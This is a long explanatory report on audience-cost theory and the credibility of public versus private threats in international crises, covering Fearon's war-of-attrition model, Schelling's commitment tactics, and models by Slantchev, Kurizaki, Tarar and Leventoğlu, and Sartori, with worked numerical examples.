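# Public and private threats: audience costs and the credibility of coercion

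## Threats, credibility and the idea of audience costs

In international relations, coercion is the use of threats, sometimes backed by limited force, to change what another state does. It differs from conquest because the target can still comply or refuse. A coercive threat therefore depends on being believed, and scholars have long argued about what makes a threat believable. Audience-cost theory, one influential answer, holds that a leader who publicly threatens another state and then backs down is punished politically at home, that foreign governments know this, and that they therefore take a public threat more seriously than a private one. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) gave the theory its modern form by modelling crises in which the penalty for backing down grows as a public confrontation goes on. Political scientists and historians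 have since disputed nearly every step of the argument.

In this report, the threatener is the state that issues a threat, and the target is the state that has to respond to it.

### Deterrence and compellence

A threat may aim to prevent something, which is deterrence, or to bring something about. English had no settled word for the second aim until the economist Thomas Schelling called it compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy. He explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others from passing, because anyone who hits the parked car has chosen the collision. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder task. He must drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can avert the crash.

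Compellence often begins with pressure that continues until the target gives in. In June 1945 French troops occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until they withdrew. The French depended on American supplies, and they complied. A compellent threat also needs a deadline and some indication of how far the target must go, whereas a deterrent demand to stay put is already clear. Both kinds of threat must also assure the target that complying will keep it safe. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes he won't be shot for standing still.

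### Capability, resolve and the reason to exaggerate

The target of a threat has to judge the threatener's capability to carry it out and its resolve, which is its willingness to do so despite the consequences. Schelling remarked that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the same troops would defend France. Since the army was the same, the doubt was about resolve. Intelligence services can count tanks, but a government's willingness to use them is harder to observe. This makes it possible to bluff, that is, to make a threat that one would not carry out if the target resisted.

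In 1914, German leaders could have asked the British and Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that nobody could have trusted the reply, and he uses a small bargaining model to explain why. One state can seize any share of a disputed good. A second state, which wants to deter the seizure, then either accepts the loss or fights. Let *p* be the probability that the seizing state would win a war, and *c* the cost of war to the second state, measured in the same units as the good. The second state will accept any seizure up to *p* + *c* and fight over anything larger.

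A hypothetical example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose the odds of victory are even, so *p* is 0.5, and war would cost the seizing state 0.1. A resolved defender, whose cost of war is also 0.1, fights if it loses more than 0.6 of the good. An irresolute defender, whose cost is 0.3, fights only if it loses more than 0.8. The seizing state does not know which type it faces but thinks the irresolute type is three times as likely. If it takes 0.6, it keeps 0.6 for certain. If it takes 0.8, it keeps that much three times in four and otherwise gets a war worth 0.4 to it (the even chance of winning, less the cost), for an average of 0.7. It therefore takes 0.8, and one time in four the result is a war that neither side wanted.

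If the defender announces beforehand what it would fight for, it gains by making whichever announcement leads to the smaller seizure, whether or not it is resolved. The announcement therefore doesn't reveal whether the defender is resolved, and the seizing state acts as it would have without it. A message like this, which carries no penalty for the sender whether true or false, is called cheap talk. Fearon allowed for an exception when states deal with each other repeatedly in similar circumstances, because a reputation is then worth protecting.

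He found an example of the problem in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning did little to change German beliefs, although Russia did go to war.

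Governments have reasons to hide their strength or determination as well as to exaggerate them. An adversary that learns of a capability may prepare for it, a planned first strike may lose its surprise, and a state that reveals its willingness to fight may look like the aggressor.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A message is informative when a bluffer would hesitate to send it, and leaders usually achieve this by attaching a cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways they do so.

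A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at once, whatever happens later. A customer who flies across the country to complain in person, when she could have phoned, cannot get the fare back, and the manager can infer that the complaint matters to her. The standard military example is mobilising troops, which costs money before any fighting starts. In the pure case, the expense reveals that the sender was already willing to fight, because a government that cared little would not have spent the money, but it does not make the sender any more willing.

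Tying hands, by contrast, penalizes the sender only if it later backs down, which changes what it will want to do at that point. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives an everyday example. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the contract. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. He would therefore refuse to pay more than $16,000, and the seller must accept that price or lose the sale.

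The Formosa resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress backed the defence of the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, is a military counterpart. Schelling thought the resolution and the accompanying treaty were meant mainly for China and the Soviet Union. In his view, they strengthened the existing American obligation by making retreat intolerably damaging to US prestige.

Real signals usually combine sunk costs with tied hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation, the textbook sunk cost, also ties hands, because it raises the probability of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. On Fearon's reading, the mobilisation also created large audience costs when President Clinton signalled that he would intervene in Haiti. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which the sender commits to paying in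 the future, and reducible costs, which the sender has already paid but can recover by following through. Building a nuclear base on an ally's soil is a sunk cost, and the years of upkeep are installment costs.

Quek also ran experiments on all four types. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If governments judge as Quek's participants did, a leader who risks only mild embarrassment at home does not make a threat more credible by issuing it in public.

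### Commitment before an audience

Schelling described deliberate public commitment long before anyone used the term "audience costs". His 1956 essay, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, starts from the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In one of his examples, union leaders want $2 an hour and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. Management can then see that the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60. He thought diplomats did the same when they made public statements "calculated to arouse a public opinion that permits no concessions to be made".

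Schelling also saw that the tactic works only if both the opening position and the final outcome are public, because if either stays secret nobody can tell that the negotiator gave way. A party that has no public of its own may try to exclude the other side's public, and two parties that both fear deadlock may agree to negotiate in secret. He suspected that democratic and totalitarian governments would differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion, a conjecture that later became a research programme.

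The house buyer's bet has a weakness, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling's remedy was to bet with many people at once, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. A national public resembles that crowd of bettors, since a foreign government can hardly pay millions of citizens to forgive their leader. The leader can still try to persuade them, and whether this works is an empirical question.

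An audience cost is the domestic political penalty a leader incurs for escalating or threatening in public and then backing down. Weeks (2008) specifies in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that the audience must regard backing down after a threat as worse than conceding without having made one. Suppose a president would lose ten points of approval by silently allowing an invasion, and twenty-five by vowing to stop it and then allowing it. The audience cost is the fifteen-point difference. The other ten points are lost because of the invasion itself, and the president would lose them even without making a threat.

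Audience costs are one of several ways to tie hands. Stationing troops where an attack would kill them is another. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop the Soviet army, and Schelling wrote of what its soldiers could do, "Bluntly, they can die." The garrison's destruction would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war, with or without a presidential promise. Evidence that public threats work poorly would not show that this kind of commitment also works poorly.

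### Public threats, private threats and the ground between

A public threat is one that both the target and the threatener's own citizens can hear. A private threat reaches only the target's government, through diplomats, envoys or secret messages. Trager's standard example of private communication, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, is a message that Germany sent Russia through diplomatic channels. In his account, Germany's leaders therefore staked no reputation before a domestic audience, and their actions carried no explicit cost. By the reasoning so far, Russia should have learned nothing from the message. The main dispute between audience-cost theory and its rivals is whether and why such messages nonetheless carry information.

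Many threats fit neither definition neatly. Officials leak a warning to a newspaper without putting the leader's name to it. A government warns an adversary in secret but tells its allies, and would lose face with them if it backed down. A ruler makes a threat in front of his own inner circle. Schelling recounts an episode with several of these features. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin they would burn, and that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically"; the colleagues around the table repeated the last word in chorus. Harriman then published an account of the meeting in *Life*. Millions of Americans could read the threat, but this did little to bind Khrushchev because the target's citizens had no say over his career. The men at the table did have a say, as they and other party leaders showed when they removed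 him in 1964.

The word "audience" covers more than voters. Fearon counted kings, rival ministers, opposition politicians, Senate committees and politburos among past audiences, along with the mass publics that newspapers created from the mid-nineteenth century. Weeks argues that most authoritarian leaders answer to elites who can punish them much as voters can, provided the elites can coordinate without the leader's police finding out first. A threat these elites hear may bind the leader even if ordinary citizens never learn of it.

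### Four conditions

For a public threat to gain credibility from audience costs, four things must hold together.

1. The threat is public, and specific enough that people can tell afterwards whether the leader carried it out.
2. Citizens would punish the leader for retreating, and would do so more severely than if the leader had never made the threat.
3. The target's government knows this.
4. The target changes its conduct because it knows this.

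Leaders often have reason to make vague threats, which leave them a way to back down, but an adversary will expect them to use it. Schelling saw the Berlin Wall as an example. The Western commitment to the western sectors was precise, but the commitment to the city as a whole was ambiguous, so when the wall went up Western governments could interpret their obligation as not requiring force. Citizens can punish a leader for backing down only if they learn of it. Weeks cites an argument by Slantchev that audience costs are higher in democracies only where press freedom is strongly protected. Even when a leader would be punished, the target may not know it, because outsiders may be unable to judge what a leader risks in a new democracy or an unstable dictatorship.

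The final condition is the easiest to mistake for something else. A target may believe a public threat completely and still refuse, because it cares more about the issue. It may also yield to one for reasons unrelated to the threatener's voters, such as the size of the threatener's army.

Historians' case studies bear on whether leaders really make binding threats, and survey experiments with citizens bear on whether retreat brings punishment. Declassified documents and experiments with foreign respondents help show what targets know. The documents also bear on whether targets change course, as do statistical records of past crises. The historical evidence is distorted by a selection effect. Leaders who expect punishment for a failed bluff avoid bluffing in public, so the penalties that matter most may seldom appear in the record.

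## Fearon's model: why backing down in public must be costly

The target learns more from a public threat when audience costs deter more bluffers. Suppose the target puts the probability that the threatener is resolved at 0.45, so that of 100 governments in the threatener's position, 45 would fight if the target resisted and 55 would not. All 100 can make a private threat without penalty, so receiving one leaves the target's belief at 0.45. If the threat is public and audience costs deter half of the bluffers, all 45 resolved governments still make it but only 27.5 bluffers do, and the target's belief rises to 45/72.5, or 0.62. If audience costs deter four bluffers in five, 11 remain and the belief rises to 45/56, or 0.80.

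Each bluffer faces a bet. Let *v* be what it gains if the target yields, *q* the probability that the target does yield, and *a* the audience cost it pays if the target resists. It keeps quiet when

*qv* < (1 − *q*)*a*

or, in words, when the expected punishment outweighs the expected gain. For a private threat *a* is zero, so as long as the target sometimes yields, every bluffer threatens. (Kurizaki and others reject that premise, with models in which private threats do carry information.) For a public threat, suppose that the target yields half the time and the audience cost is 6. Any bluffer who values the prize at less than 6 then keeps quiet.

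Deterring some bluffers makes bluffing more attractive to others, because the target takes the remaining threats more seriously and yields more often. If it yields six times in ten, the same audience cost deters only bluffers who value the prize at less than 4, so some who had dropped out start bluffing again. Some bluffing therefore tends to survive, and a public threat can become much more believable and still be a bluff.

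### The war of attrition

Fearon turned this single bet into a contest that unfolds over time. Economists call such a game a war of attrition. The first side to give up loses, although neither side has to fight. Each state both makes threats and faces them. The notation below comes from Özyurt's *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (2014), which restates Fearon's game and reverses the sign on the cost of war.

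Two states dispute a prize worth *v* to each. At every moment, each state can attack, quit, or escalate, which means keeping the public confrontation going. If one state quits, the other takes the prize, and the quitter incurs an audience cost of *c* × *t*, where *t* is the time since the crisis became public and *c* is the rate at which that state's audience costs grow. If either state attacks before the other quits, each gets −*w*, where *w* is its cost of fighting minus what it expects to gain by fighting. Each state knows its own *w* but can only guess at the other's.

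Suppose the prize is worth 10 and war costs each side *w* = 6. Audience costs grow at a rate *c* of 2 per unit of time for state 1 and 1 for state 2. Retreat becomes as bad as war when *ct* = *w*, so state 1 reaches this point at time *w*/*c* = 3 and state 2 at time 6. After that, a state would rather fight than back down, even if it entered the crisis with no intention of fighting, because its audience costs have tied its hands.

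If both states knew all these numbers, there would be no crisis. State 2 would see that its opponent will pass the point of no return at time 3, leaving State 2 to retreat at a cost of 3 or accept a war at a cost of 6. It would do better to concede at the outset, when retreat costs nothing, so State 1 would take the prize.

Fearon's states don't know each other's war costs, so some of them hold out in the hope that the opponent will back down first. Let *t*\* be the last moment at which anyone still backs down. By then, every state whose war cost is above *ct*\* has backed down, and those whose war cost is below it never will. If *t*\* is 3, and *c* is 2 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, state 1 stands firm whenever its war cost is below 6, but state 2 does so only if its war cost is below 3. If their war costs come from the same range, state 1 is therefore more likely never to back down.

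The states that do give way spread their concessions over time. Consider a wavering leader of state 1 who is wondering whether to hold on a little longer. Waiting adds to the audience cost at a rate of 2. Against that, state 2 may quit in the meantime, and state 1 would then gain the prize and escape the audience cost it had built up, a swing of 10 + 2*t*. If waiting were clearly the better choice, no leader of state 1 would ever quit, and a wavering state 2 would have no reason to hold on. If quitting were clearly better, every wavering leader of state 1 would quit at once, and state 2 would gain by waiting a moment to let it happen. The game is stable only when the two choices balance, and they balance when state 2 quits at a rate of 2/(10 + 2*t*). In general, a state's quitting rate at time *t* is

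*c*ⱼ / (*v* + *tc*ⱼ)

where *c*ⱼ is the *opponent's* audience-cost rate. At the start, state 2 quits at a rate of 0.2 and state 1 at a rate of 0.1. By time 3 the rates have fallen to 0.125 and 0.077, because a side that has come so far has more to lose by stopping and will hold on for a smaller chance of success.

Calculating how often each outcome occurs also requires the probability that each side is resolved. Özyurt simplifies Fearon's range of war costs to two types of leader: resolved ones, who never back down, and flexible ones, who will do so if it benefits them. Suppose each state has a probability of 0.2 of being resolved. State 2 then backs down at the outset in 68 percent of cases and is the first to back down later in another 11 percent. State 1 backs down first in only 6 percent. In the remaining 15 percent, neither has backed down by time 3, and most of those crises become wars.

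Beliefs change during the crisis, as they did in the one-shot example. If state 2 does not concede at the outset, the probability that it is resolved jumps from 0.2 to 0.625, and by time 3 it has reached 1. Fearon argued that audience costs let leaders learn in this way whether an adversary would rather settle or fight. In this example, some leaders learn this too late. A flexible state 1 that attacks at time 3 knows that its opponent is resolved, but backing down has become as costly for it as war.

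### Why power and interests drop out

In Fearon's game, the side with the larger audience costs is always less likely to back down. He suggested that this would favour democracies, a claim that later scholars tested against the record of past crises. His other main, less intuitive result is that observable military power and observable interests have no direct effect on which side backs down once the crisis has begun.

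The formula for the quitting rate explains part of this, since it does not include the cost of war. If war cost each side 8 instead of 6, state 1 would reach its point of no return at time 4 instead of time 3, and the chance that state 2 concedes at the outset would fall from 68 to 64 percent. After the outset, both states would quit at the same rates as before. Changing the value of the prize does alter the rates, but for both sides. If the prize were worth 20, each state would start out quitting half as fast, and state 2 would still quit twice as fast as state 1.

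In Fearon's model, a visible imbalance between the two sides does not predict which one backs down once a crisis has escalated, because it has already affected which states are still in the contest. Suppose everyone can see that state 2 has the weaker army. Most governments in its position would concede before a public confrontation starts, while they can do so without audience costs. One that goes ahead anyway must have some hidden reason, perhaps an unusual indifference to the costs of war, and the opponent will take that into account. Power and interests therefore still strongly affect which disputes become public crises and how many of those end at the first exchange, but a sample of crises that escalated is a poor place to look for their influence.

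### When larger audience costs hurt

In Fearon's model a leader always gains by being able to generate larger audience costs. Özyurt showed that this depends on where resolve comes from. Fearon's leaders are resolved because war would cost them little compared with retreat, so audience costs add to their number. Özyurt's resolved leaders may refuse to back down for reasons that have nothing to do with the prize or the likely course of a war. A leader might believe, for example, that domestic politicians would never ratify a concession. If *z* is the probability that a state has such a leader, the state with the larger audience costs has the advantage only when

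*v*/*w* > *z*/(1 − *z*)

With a prize of 10 and a war cost of 6, the condition holds when *z* is below 0.625. Above that, the advantage shifts to the state with smaller audience costs. The table compares the earlier example with one in which each side is probably resolved.

| | *z* = 0.2 | *z* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Last time at which anyone backs down | 3 | 1.25 |
| Chance that state 1 concedes at the outset | 0 | 0.10 |
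| Chance that state 2 concedes at the outset | 0.68 | 0 |
| Expected payoff of a flexible state 1 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Expected payoff of a flexible state 2 | 0 | 1 |

When *z* is 0.8, each side expects the other to be immovable, and flexible leaders give up long before audience costs could push them into war. The contest is then about reputation. Flexible leaders in state 2 quit at a faster rate, so holding out for a given time is stronger evidence of resolve for state 2 than for state 1. State 2 can convince its opponent by time 1.25, whereas state 1 would need until time 2.5. State 1's audience costs grow while it waits but never make it desperate enough to fight, so they only hurt it.

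Özyurt adds that how the costs arise also matters. Suppose a leader who backs down incurs a fixed cost *d* plus a cost that grows with time. If two states' costs grow at the same rate, the one with the larger *d* always has the advantage. A state whose costs grow faster has the advantage only if *z* is below (*v* + *d*)/(*v* + *w*). A leader may therefore do better to stake a great deal at once, with an explicit ultimatum, than to let embarrassment accumulate through weeks of press coverage. *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* extends the result to a wider class of cost functions and lets the players choose how quickly their own costs grow.

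Özyurt used the model to explain why leaders make binding public threats in some crises but not in others. President George H. W. Bush threatened Iraq explicitly after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but he and President Clinton kept their policy on Bosnia vague. Britain made only mild threats against Iran in the Abadan crisis of 1951 but gave Argentina serious warnings over the Falklands in 1982. Özyurt did not estimate the stakes or the prior beliefs in any of these cases, so they illustrate the argument without testing it.

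Larger audience costs may also affect whether a dispute starts. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018) built Fearon's idea into a game in which countries face each other repeatedly, and estimated the game from data on disputes. A country that cannot easily back down is more dangerous to challenge, and they found that this deterrent effect dominates. By their estimate, higher audience costs in every country would make the world more peaceful. Fearon's game leaves out this benefit because it begins with the crisis already under way.

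### Armies, bargaining leverage and opposition parties

Slantchev built a game in which mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. A defender who holds some territory decides how much to mobilise. A challenger, who alone knows how much it wants the territory, then mobilises in turn or drops the matter. If the challenger mobilises, the defender can give up, attack or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger chooses between fighting and backing down.

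Bluffing is possible again in this game. A leader who can tie his hands for free can stake so much on a threat that no bluffer dares to copy him, and he never suffers the penalty for backing down because the opponent submits. Troops cost money even when the threat works, so a resolved challenger will mobilise only a limited number, which some bluffers can afford to match. In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, war would cost the challenger 0.35, on a scale where 1 is the most it could value the territory. The defender mobilises very little and yields to any challenger that mobilises 0.33. About 13 percent of the challengers that do so are bluffing, but the defender yields because the other 87 percent would fight and the challenger's troops have made fighting less attractive.

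In a second example, the challenger's cost of war is only 0.01. The defender now mobilises heavily, and 30 percent of the challenger's mobilisations lead to war. In these cases both governments' threats are credible and both know it, but they still fight because each prefers war to yielding.

Slantchev also criticised the audience-cost mechanism. Nothing physical limits how much a leader can stake on a public threat, so it is hard to say how strongly a given threat commits him. The mechanism also requires that retreat become worse than war, and Slantchev called it "heroic" to assume that losing something as vague as national honour could be worse than mass death and destruction.

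A public threat might be useful even if the audience cost is far smaller than that. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, found that audience costs too small to commit a leader to war can still make war less likely. An earlier working paper, *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2008), explains the mechanism. In it, the states dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and one of them makes the other an offer.

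In a hypothetical example that follows their reasoning, a state makes an offer without knowing how resolved its opponent is. A highly resolved opponent will fight unless it receives 0.6 of the territory, while a less resolved one will settle for 0.4. The first state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the opponent is highly resolved, and it would get 0.3 from a war. It faces the same gamble as the seizing state in the earlier bargaining example. Offering 0.6 leaves it 0.4 for certain, while offering 0.4 brings it an average of 0.48 and a 40 percent risk of war, so it makes the smaller offer.

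Now suppose the opponent publicly demands 0.58, whichever type it is. The highly resolved type's minimum stays at 0.6, which is already above the demand. The less resolved type would incur an audience cost for accepting much less than it had demanded, which might raise its minimum to 0.55. Offering 0.55 would save the first state little compared with offering 0.6 and would still risk war, so it would leave the first state with an average of only 0.39. The first state therefore offers 0.6, which both types accept, and there is no war.

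The first state learns nothing from the declaration, because both types made it. The declaration worked by making the opponent harder to satisfy with a small offer. Tarar and Leventoğlu found that public commitments convey information poorly when the disputed good is divisible. If a moderate demand persuaded the other side to make a large offer, the less resolved type would make the same demand. The highly resolved type can set itself apart only by demanding more than the other side would ever concede, and war follows anyway. Quek found that tied hands made a signal more credible only when the costs were high. Even so, a mild audience cost may win the threatener a better offer without changing the target's beliefs.

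An open political system can also inform a foreign government by means other than audience costs. Schultz's *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) models a crisis in which a government and an opposition party each declare publicly whether they support using force, and the rival state hears both. Levy and Mabe's *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* explains that, in this model, the opposition has the same information as the government and wants only to win office. It endorses the threat if it expects a successful and popular war, so that it can share the credit, and objects if it expects failure, so that it can benefit from the discontent.

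Suppose that in the one-shot example the target again starts with a belief of 0.45 that the threat is genuine, and that the opposition endorses nine in ten genuine threats but only three in ten bluffs. The target's belief rises to 0.71 after an endorsement and falls to about 0.10 after an objection. A government that expects an objection therefore has little reason to bluff. Schultz concluded that an opposition party lowers the probability of war. Ramsay also found, in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, that domestic opposition during a crisis can reveal a government's private information to its rival. This mechanism requires a public threat, since an opposition party cannot endorse a threat it has not heard, but it does not require voters to punish anyone for backing down.

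Levy and Mabe question the assumption that an opposition objects only to wars it expects to go badly. The Hungarian prime minister István Tisza at first opposed a war against Serbia in July 1914 because he feared that victory would strengthen Vienna and bring more Slavs into the empire, at the expense of his own Magyars. A foreign government that took his objection as a forecast of defeat would have misread it. Oppositions may also support any war at the start because the public has rallied to the flag, so a rival can predict their support and learns nothing from it.

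### Why citizens would punish

Fearon's war of attrition model assumes that audience costs exist and rise with time. He suggested that citizens punish a leader who backs down because he has violated the national honour or shown himself to be incompetent. But bluffing is sometimes the best move, as in poker, so it isn't obvious why citizens would punish a leader for a bluff that happened to fail.

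Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, developed the idea that breaking a threat reveals incompetence. Voters cannot observe a leader's ability directly, so they judge it by how crises turn out. A capable leader can expect an intervention to go well and has less reason to abandon a promise to intervene. In Smith's equilibrium, only the least competent leaders make false promises, so voters who see a threat broken infer that their leader is incompetent and look for another. This inference holds only as long as capable leaders keep their word. If they also bluffed regularly, voters would learn little about a leader's ability from a failed bluff.

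Tarar and Leventoğlu credit Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith's 2002 article *Honest Threats* with another explanation of why citizens punish a leader who backs down. Once foreign governments have caught a leader bluffing, they discount what that leader says next, and the country can no longer rely on diplomatic warnings alone. Citizens can restore its credibility by replacing the leader with someone foreign governments still believe. This makes sense only if foreigners attach a reputation for honesty to the individual leader rather than to the country.

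One can also ask which re-election rule citizens would choose if they could commit to it in advance. Suppose their country holds half of a disputed resource. Its leader learns privately how well a war would go, then either leaves the division alone or demands more. The rival responds to a demand with an offer or a war. The leader bears only half the cost of war that an ordinary citizen does, and citizens see whether the two sides settled but not on what terms. If war would cost each country a tenth of the resource, one of the best rules is to re-elect a leader who left the division alone with probability 0.9, one who made a demand and settled with probability 0.7, and one who went to war with probability 0.65.

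Under this rule, starting a crisis and then settling lowers the leader's chance of re-election by 20 points. The penalty keeps leaders with weak positions from making demands just to collect an offer. Otherwise the rival would expect such demands and offer less to everyone. Settling is still penalized less than fighting, because citizens need to offset a leader's greater readiness for war. When the costs of war are high enough, settling is penalized more than fighting. If those costs are 0.4 for the citizens and 0.2 for the rival, an optimal rule gives a leader who settles a 0.55 chance of re-election and a leader who fights a 0.6 chance. Citizens then gain by stiffening their leader's bargaining position, and the rival offers enough to settle every challenge without a war.

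The two models rely on different punishments. The bluffer's bet at the start of this section depends on how much worse it is for a leader to threaten and retreat than to keep quiet, while Fearon's point of no return depends on how much worse it is to retreat than to fight. Sensible citizens would always impose the penalty that the bluffer fears, but they would make retreat worse than war only in some circumstances. If citizens can also see the terms of a settlement, they do best to threaten their leader with dismissal for accepting a poor one. This threat leads the rival to make a good offer, which the leader accepts, so nobody ever observes the punishment.

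All of these explanations assume that citizens find out enough to judge. Slantchev modeled how they learn whether a policy was sound. If they hear only from the leader and the opposition, who both have political motives, audience costs can arise in mixed regimes under fairly restrictive conditions, but not in autocracies or democracies. Democratic leaders need a protected press to generate them.

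## Models in which private threats work

Private threats can work because the target's government has its own citizens to consider. A government that gives in to a private threat can present the concession as its own choice, whereas after a public threat everyone can see that another state forced the concession, and the government's citizens may punish it. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) built this into a crisis game in which both governments have a domestic audience, and found that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

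### Efficient secrecy

Invented numbers, not Kurizaki's, illustrate the logic. The target holds an object it values at 40. If it resists, it keeps the object, but a resolved threatener will then start a war that lowers the target's payoff by 100. Let *r* be the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener is resolved. Resisting is worth 40 − 100*r* on average. Yielding to a private threat is worth 0, so the target yields when *r* is above 0.4. Yielding to a public threat also brings a humiliation that lowers its payoff by 30, so the target yields only when *r* is above 0.7.

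The table applies these thresholds to the beliefs from the earlier one-shot example and adds a more sceptical target, which thinks only 35 in 100 possible threateners are resolved.

| Resolved threateners in 100 | Bluffers deterred by going public | Belief and response, private threat | Belief and response, public threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | half | 0.45, yields | 0.62, resists |
| 45 | four in five | 0.45, yields | 0.80, yields |
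| 35 | four in five | 0.35, resists | 0.73, yields |

When going public deters only half of the bluffers, the public threat is more credible than the private one but still fails. Of 100 governments, 72.5 would threaten publicly. Of these, 45 end up at war, and the rest back down and incur an audience cost. If all 100 threaten privately instead, the target yields every time and nobody fights. It yields even though 55 of the 100 threats are bluffs, because resisting would give it an average payoff of −5.

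Trager points out that private threats in Kurizaki's model do not make the target think the threatener is more likely to follow through. They work by making it less damaging for the target to yield, so they need a target that already takes the danger fairly seriously. Only a public threat can change the mind of the sceptical target in the last row.

The choice of channel could also give a bluffer away. If every resolved government went public, private threats would come only from bluffers, and the target would ignore them. For private threats to work, resolved governments must therefore have their own reason to prefer secrecy. They do when a public threat would lead to war but a private one would get them what they demand. When both channels would work, they have less reason to choose secrecy, and a target that expects serious threats to be public may dismiss a private one.

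The threat must also stay secret. If the target thinks there is a probability *l* that its humiliation will leak, it yields only when *r* is above 0.4 + 0.3*l*. When *r* is 0.45, a one-in-six chance of a leak makes it resist. Some concessions, such as withdrawing an army from a province, are visible even when the threat is private, and the target's leader then needs another way to explain them at home. Kurizaki's own example is the Alaska boundary dispute, in which the United States pressed Britain over the border with Canada.

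### When both leaders commit in public

Leaders also have a reason to avoid publicity when each fears what the other will say to its own public. According to Tarar and Leventoğlu, a public demand can win a leader a better offer even when each side already knows how resolved the other is. But the other leader can make a public demand too. In a 2005 article on commitments made before negotiations, Tarar and Leventoğlu described the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to make a public demand but both are worse off if both do.

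Suppose two governments are dividing a territory worth 100. If neither commits itself in public, they split it evenly. If only one leader publicly vows to win 60, the other gives way and takes 40. If both make the vow, they still split the territory evenly, but each loses 6 in political standing for having settled for less, which leaves each with 44. Each leader does better by vowing whatever the other does, getting 60 instead of 50 if the other makes no vow and 44 instead of 40 if the other does. Both therefore vow and end up with 44, though each would have had 50 if neither had vowed.

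Vows can lead to war, not just a poor bargain, even when neither government has misjudged the other. Suppose the two sides are dividing a prize worth 100, war is worth 40 to each, and breaking a vow lowers a side's payoff by 11. An even split that breaks both vows leaves each side with 50 − 11 = 39, so both would rather fight. An uneven split doesn't help, because the side with the smaller share gets even less.

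Private talks avoid this as long as neither leader commits publicly, though both may be tempted to. A leader can gain by committing publicly if the opponent has no public that could punish backing down, because the opponent cannot credibly do the same. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest when both leaders are answerable at home.

### A reputation for honesty

Kurizaki's private threats do not change the target's beliefs. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, explained how a private message could change them. She modelled diplomacy as cheap talk in an infinitely repeated game, in which similar states face different situations over time. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate afterwards and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future, so it can have reason to be honest in order to be believed later.

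The bluffer's bet keeps its form if the audience cost *a* is replaced by *L*, the loss from not being believed in later disputes. A government keeps quiet when

*qv* < (1 − *q*)*L*

Suppose that being believed is worth 2 in each dispute, and that other governments ignore a known bluffer for the next four disputes. *L* is then 8. If the target yields half the time, the government will not bluff for any prize worth less than 8. A leader who expects only one more dispute before leaving office counts a loss of 2, and will bluff for any prize worth more than that. Honesty is valuable because disputes differ in importance, and a government that lets minor ones go can expect others to believe it when it says that a dispute is vital.

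Bluffing damages a government's reputation only if the bluff is discovered, which is harder when the threat is private. A target that yields never finds out whether the threat was genuine. A target that resists does find out, but the bluffer keeps its reputation with other governments unless the target tells them. Secrecy, which helps the target yield in Kurizaki's game, therefore weakens the penalty for bluffing in Sartori's. The reputational penalty should work best between two governments that deal with each other often, or among allies that share what they learn.

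Scholars have also disputed whether governments judge each other by past conduct. Trager cites several critics of this idea, including Robert Jervis and Daryl Press, but thinks the diplomatic record shows that reputation for keeping commitments has been an important force. In a statistical study, *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) found that a state's past actions were closely connected to later disputes, even when the circumstances differed. They argue that studies of decisions made during a crisis miss the effect of reputation on whether anyone starts a dispute in the first place. Their findings are good evidence that governments remember past conduct, but weaker evidence for Sartori's argument, because what a state did in a past dispute may show how resolved it was without showing whether its private statements were true.

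### Threats that provoke a reaction

Trager's example is a private message from Germany to Russia. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Even so, Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria, and according to the Russian diplomat Kartsov, it gave up the idea of war because Bismarck had warned it.

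Trager explains this by how Russia might have responded. Both governments knew that even a veiled threat could drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy since the war of 1870. Bismarck described this risk in a circular to his diplomats. Since Germany issued the warning despite the risk, Russia could infer that Austria mattered to Germany.

The words themselves carry no penalty in such a case. Trager compares this to a job interview. An applicant who wants a well-paid job has every reason to exaggerate his experience if the employer cannot check it. But if the job is as a pilot and the alternative is work as a steward, an applicant who has never flown has good reason to tell the truth, because an employer who believed his lie might put him at the controls.

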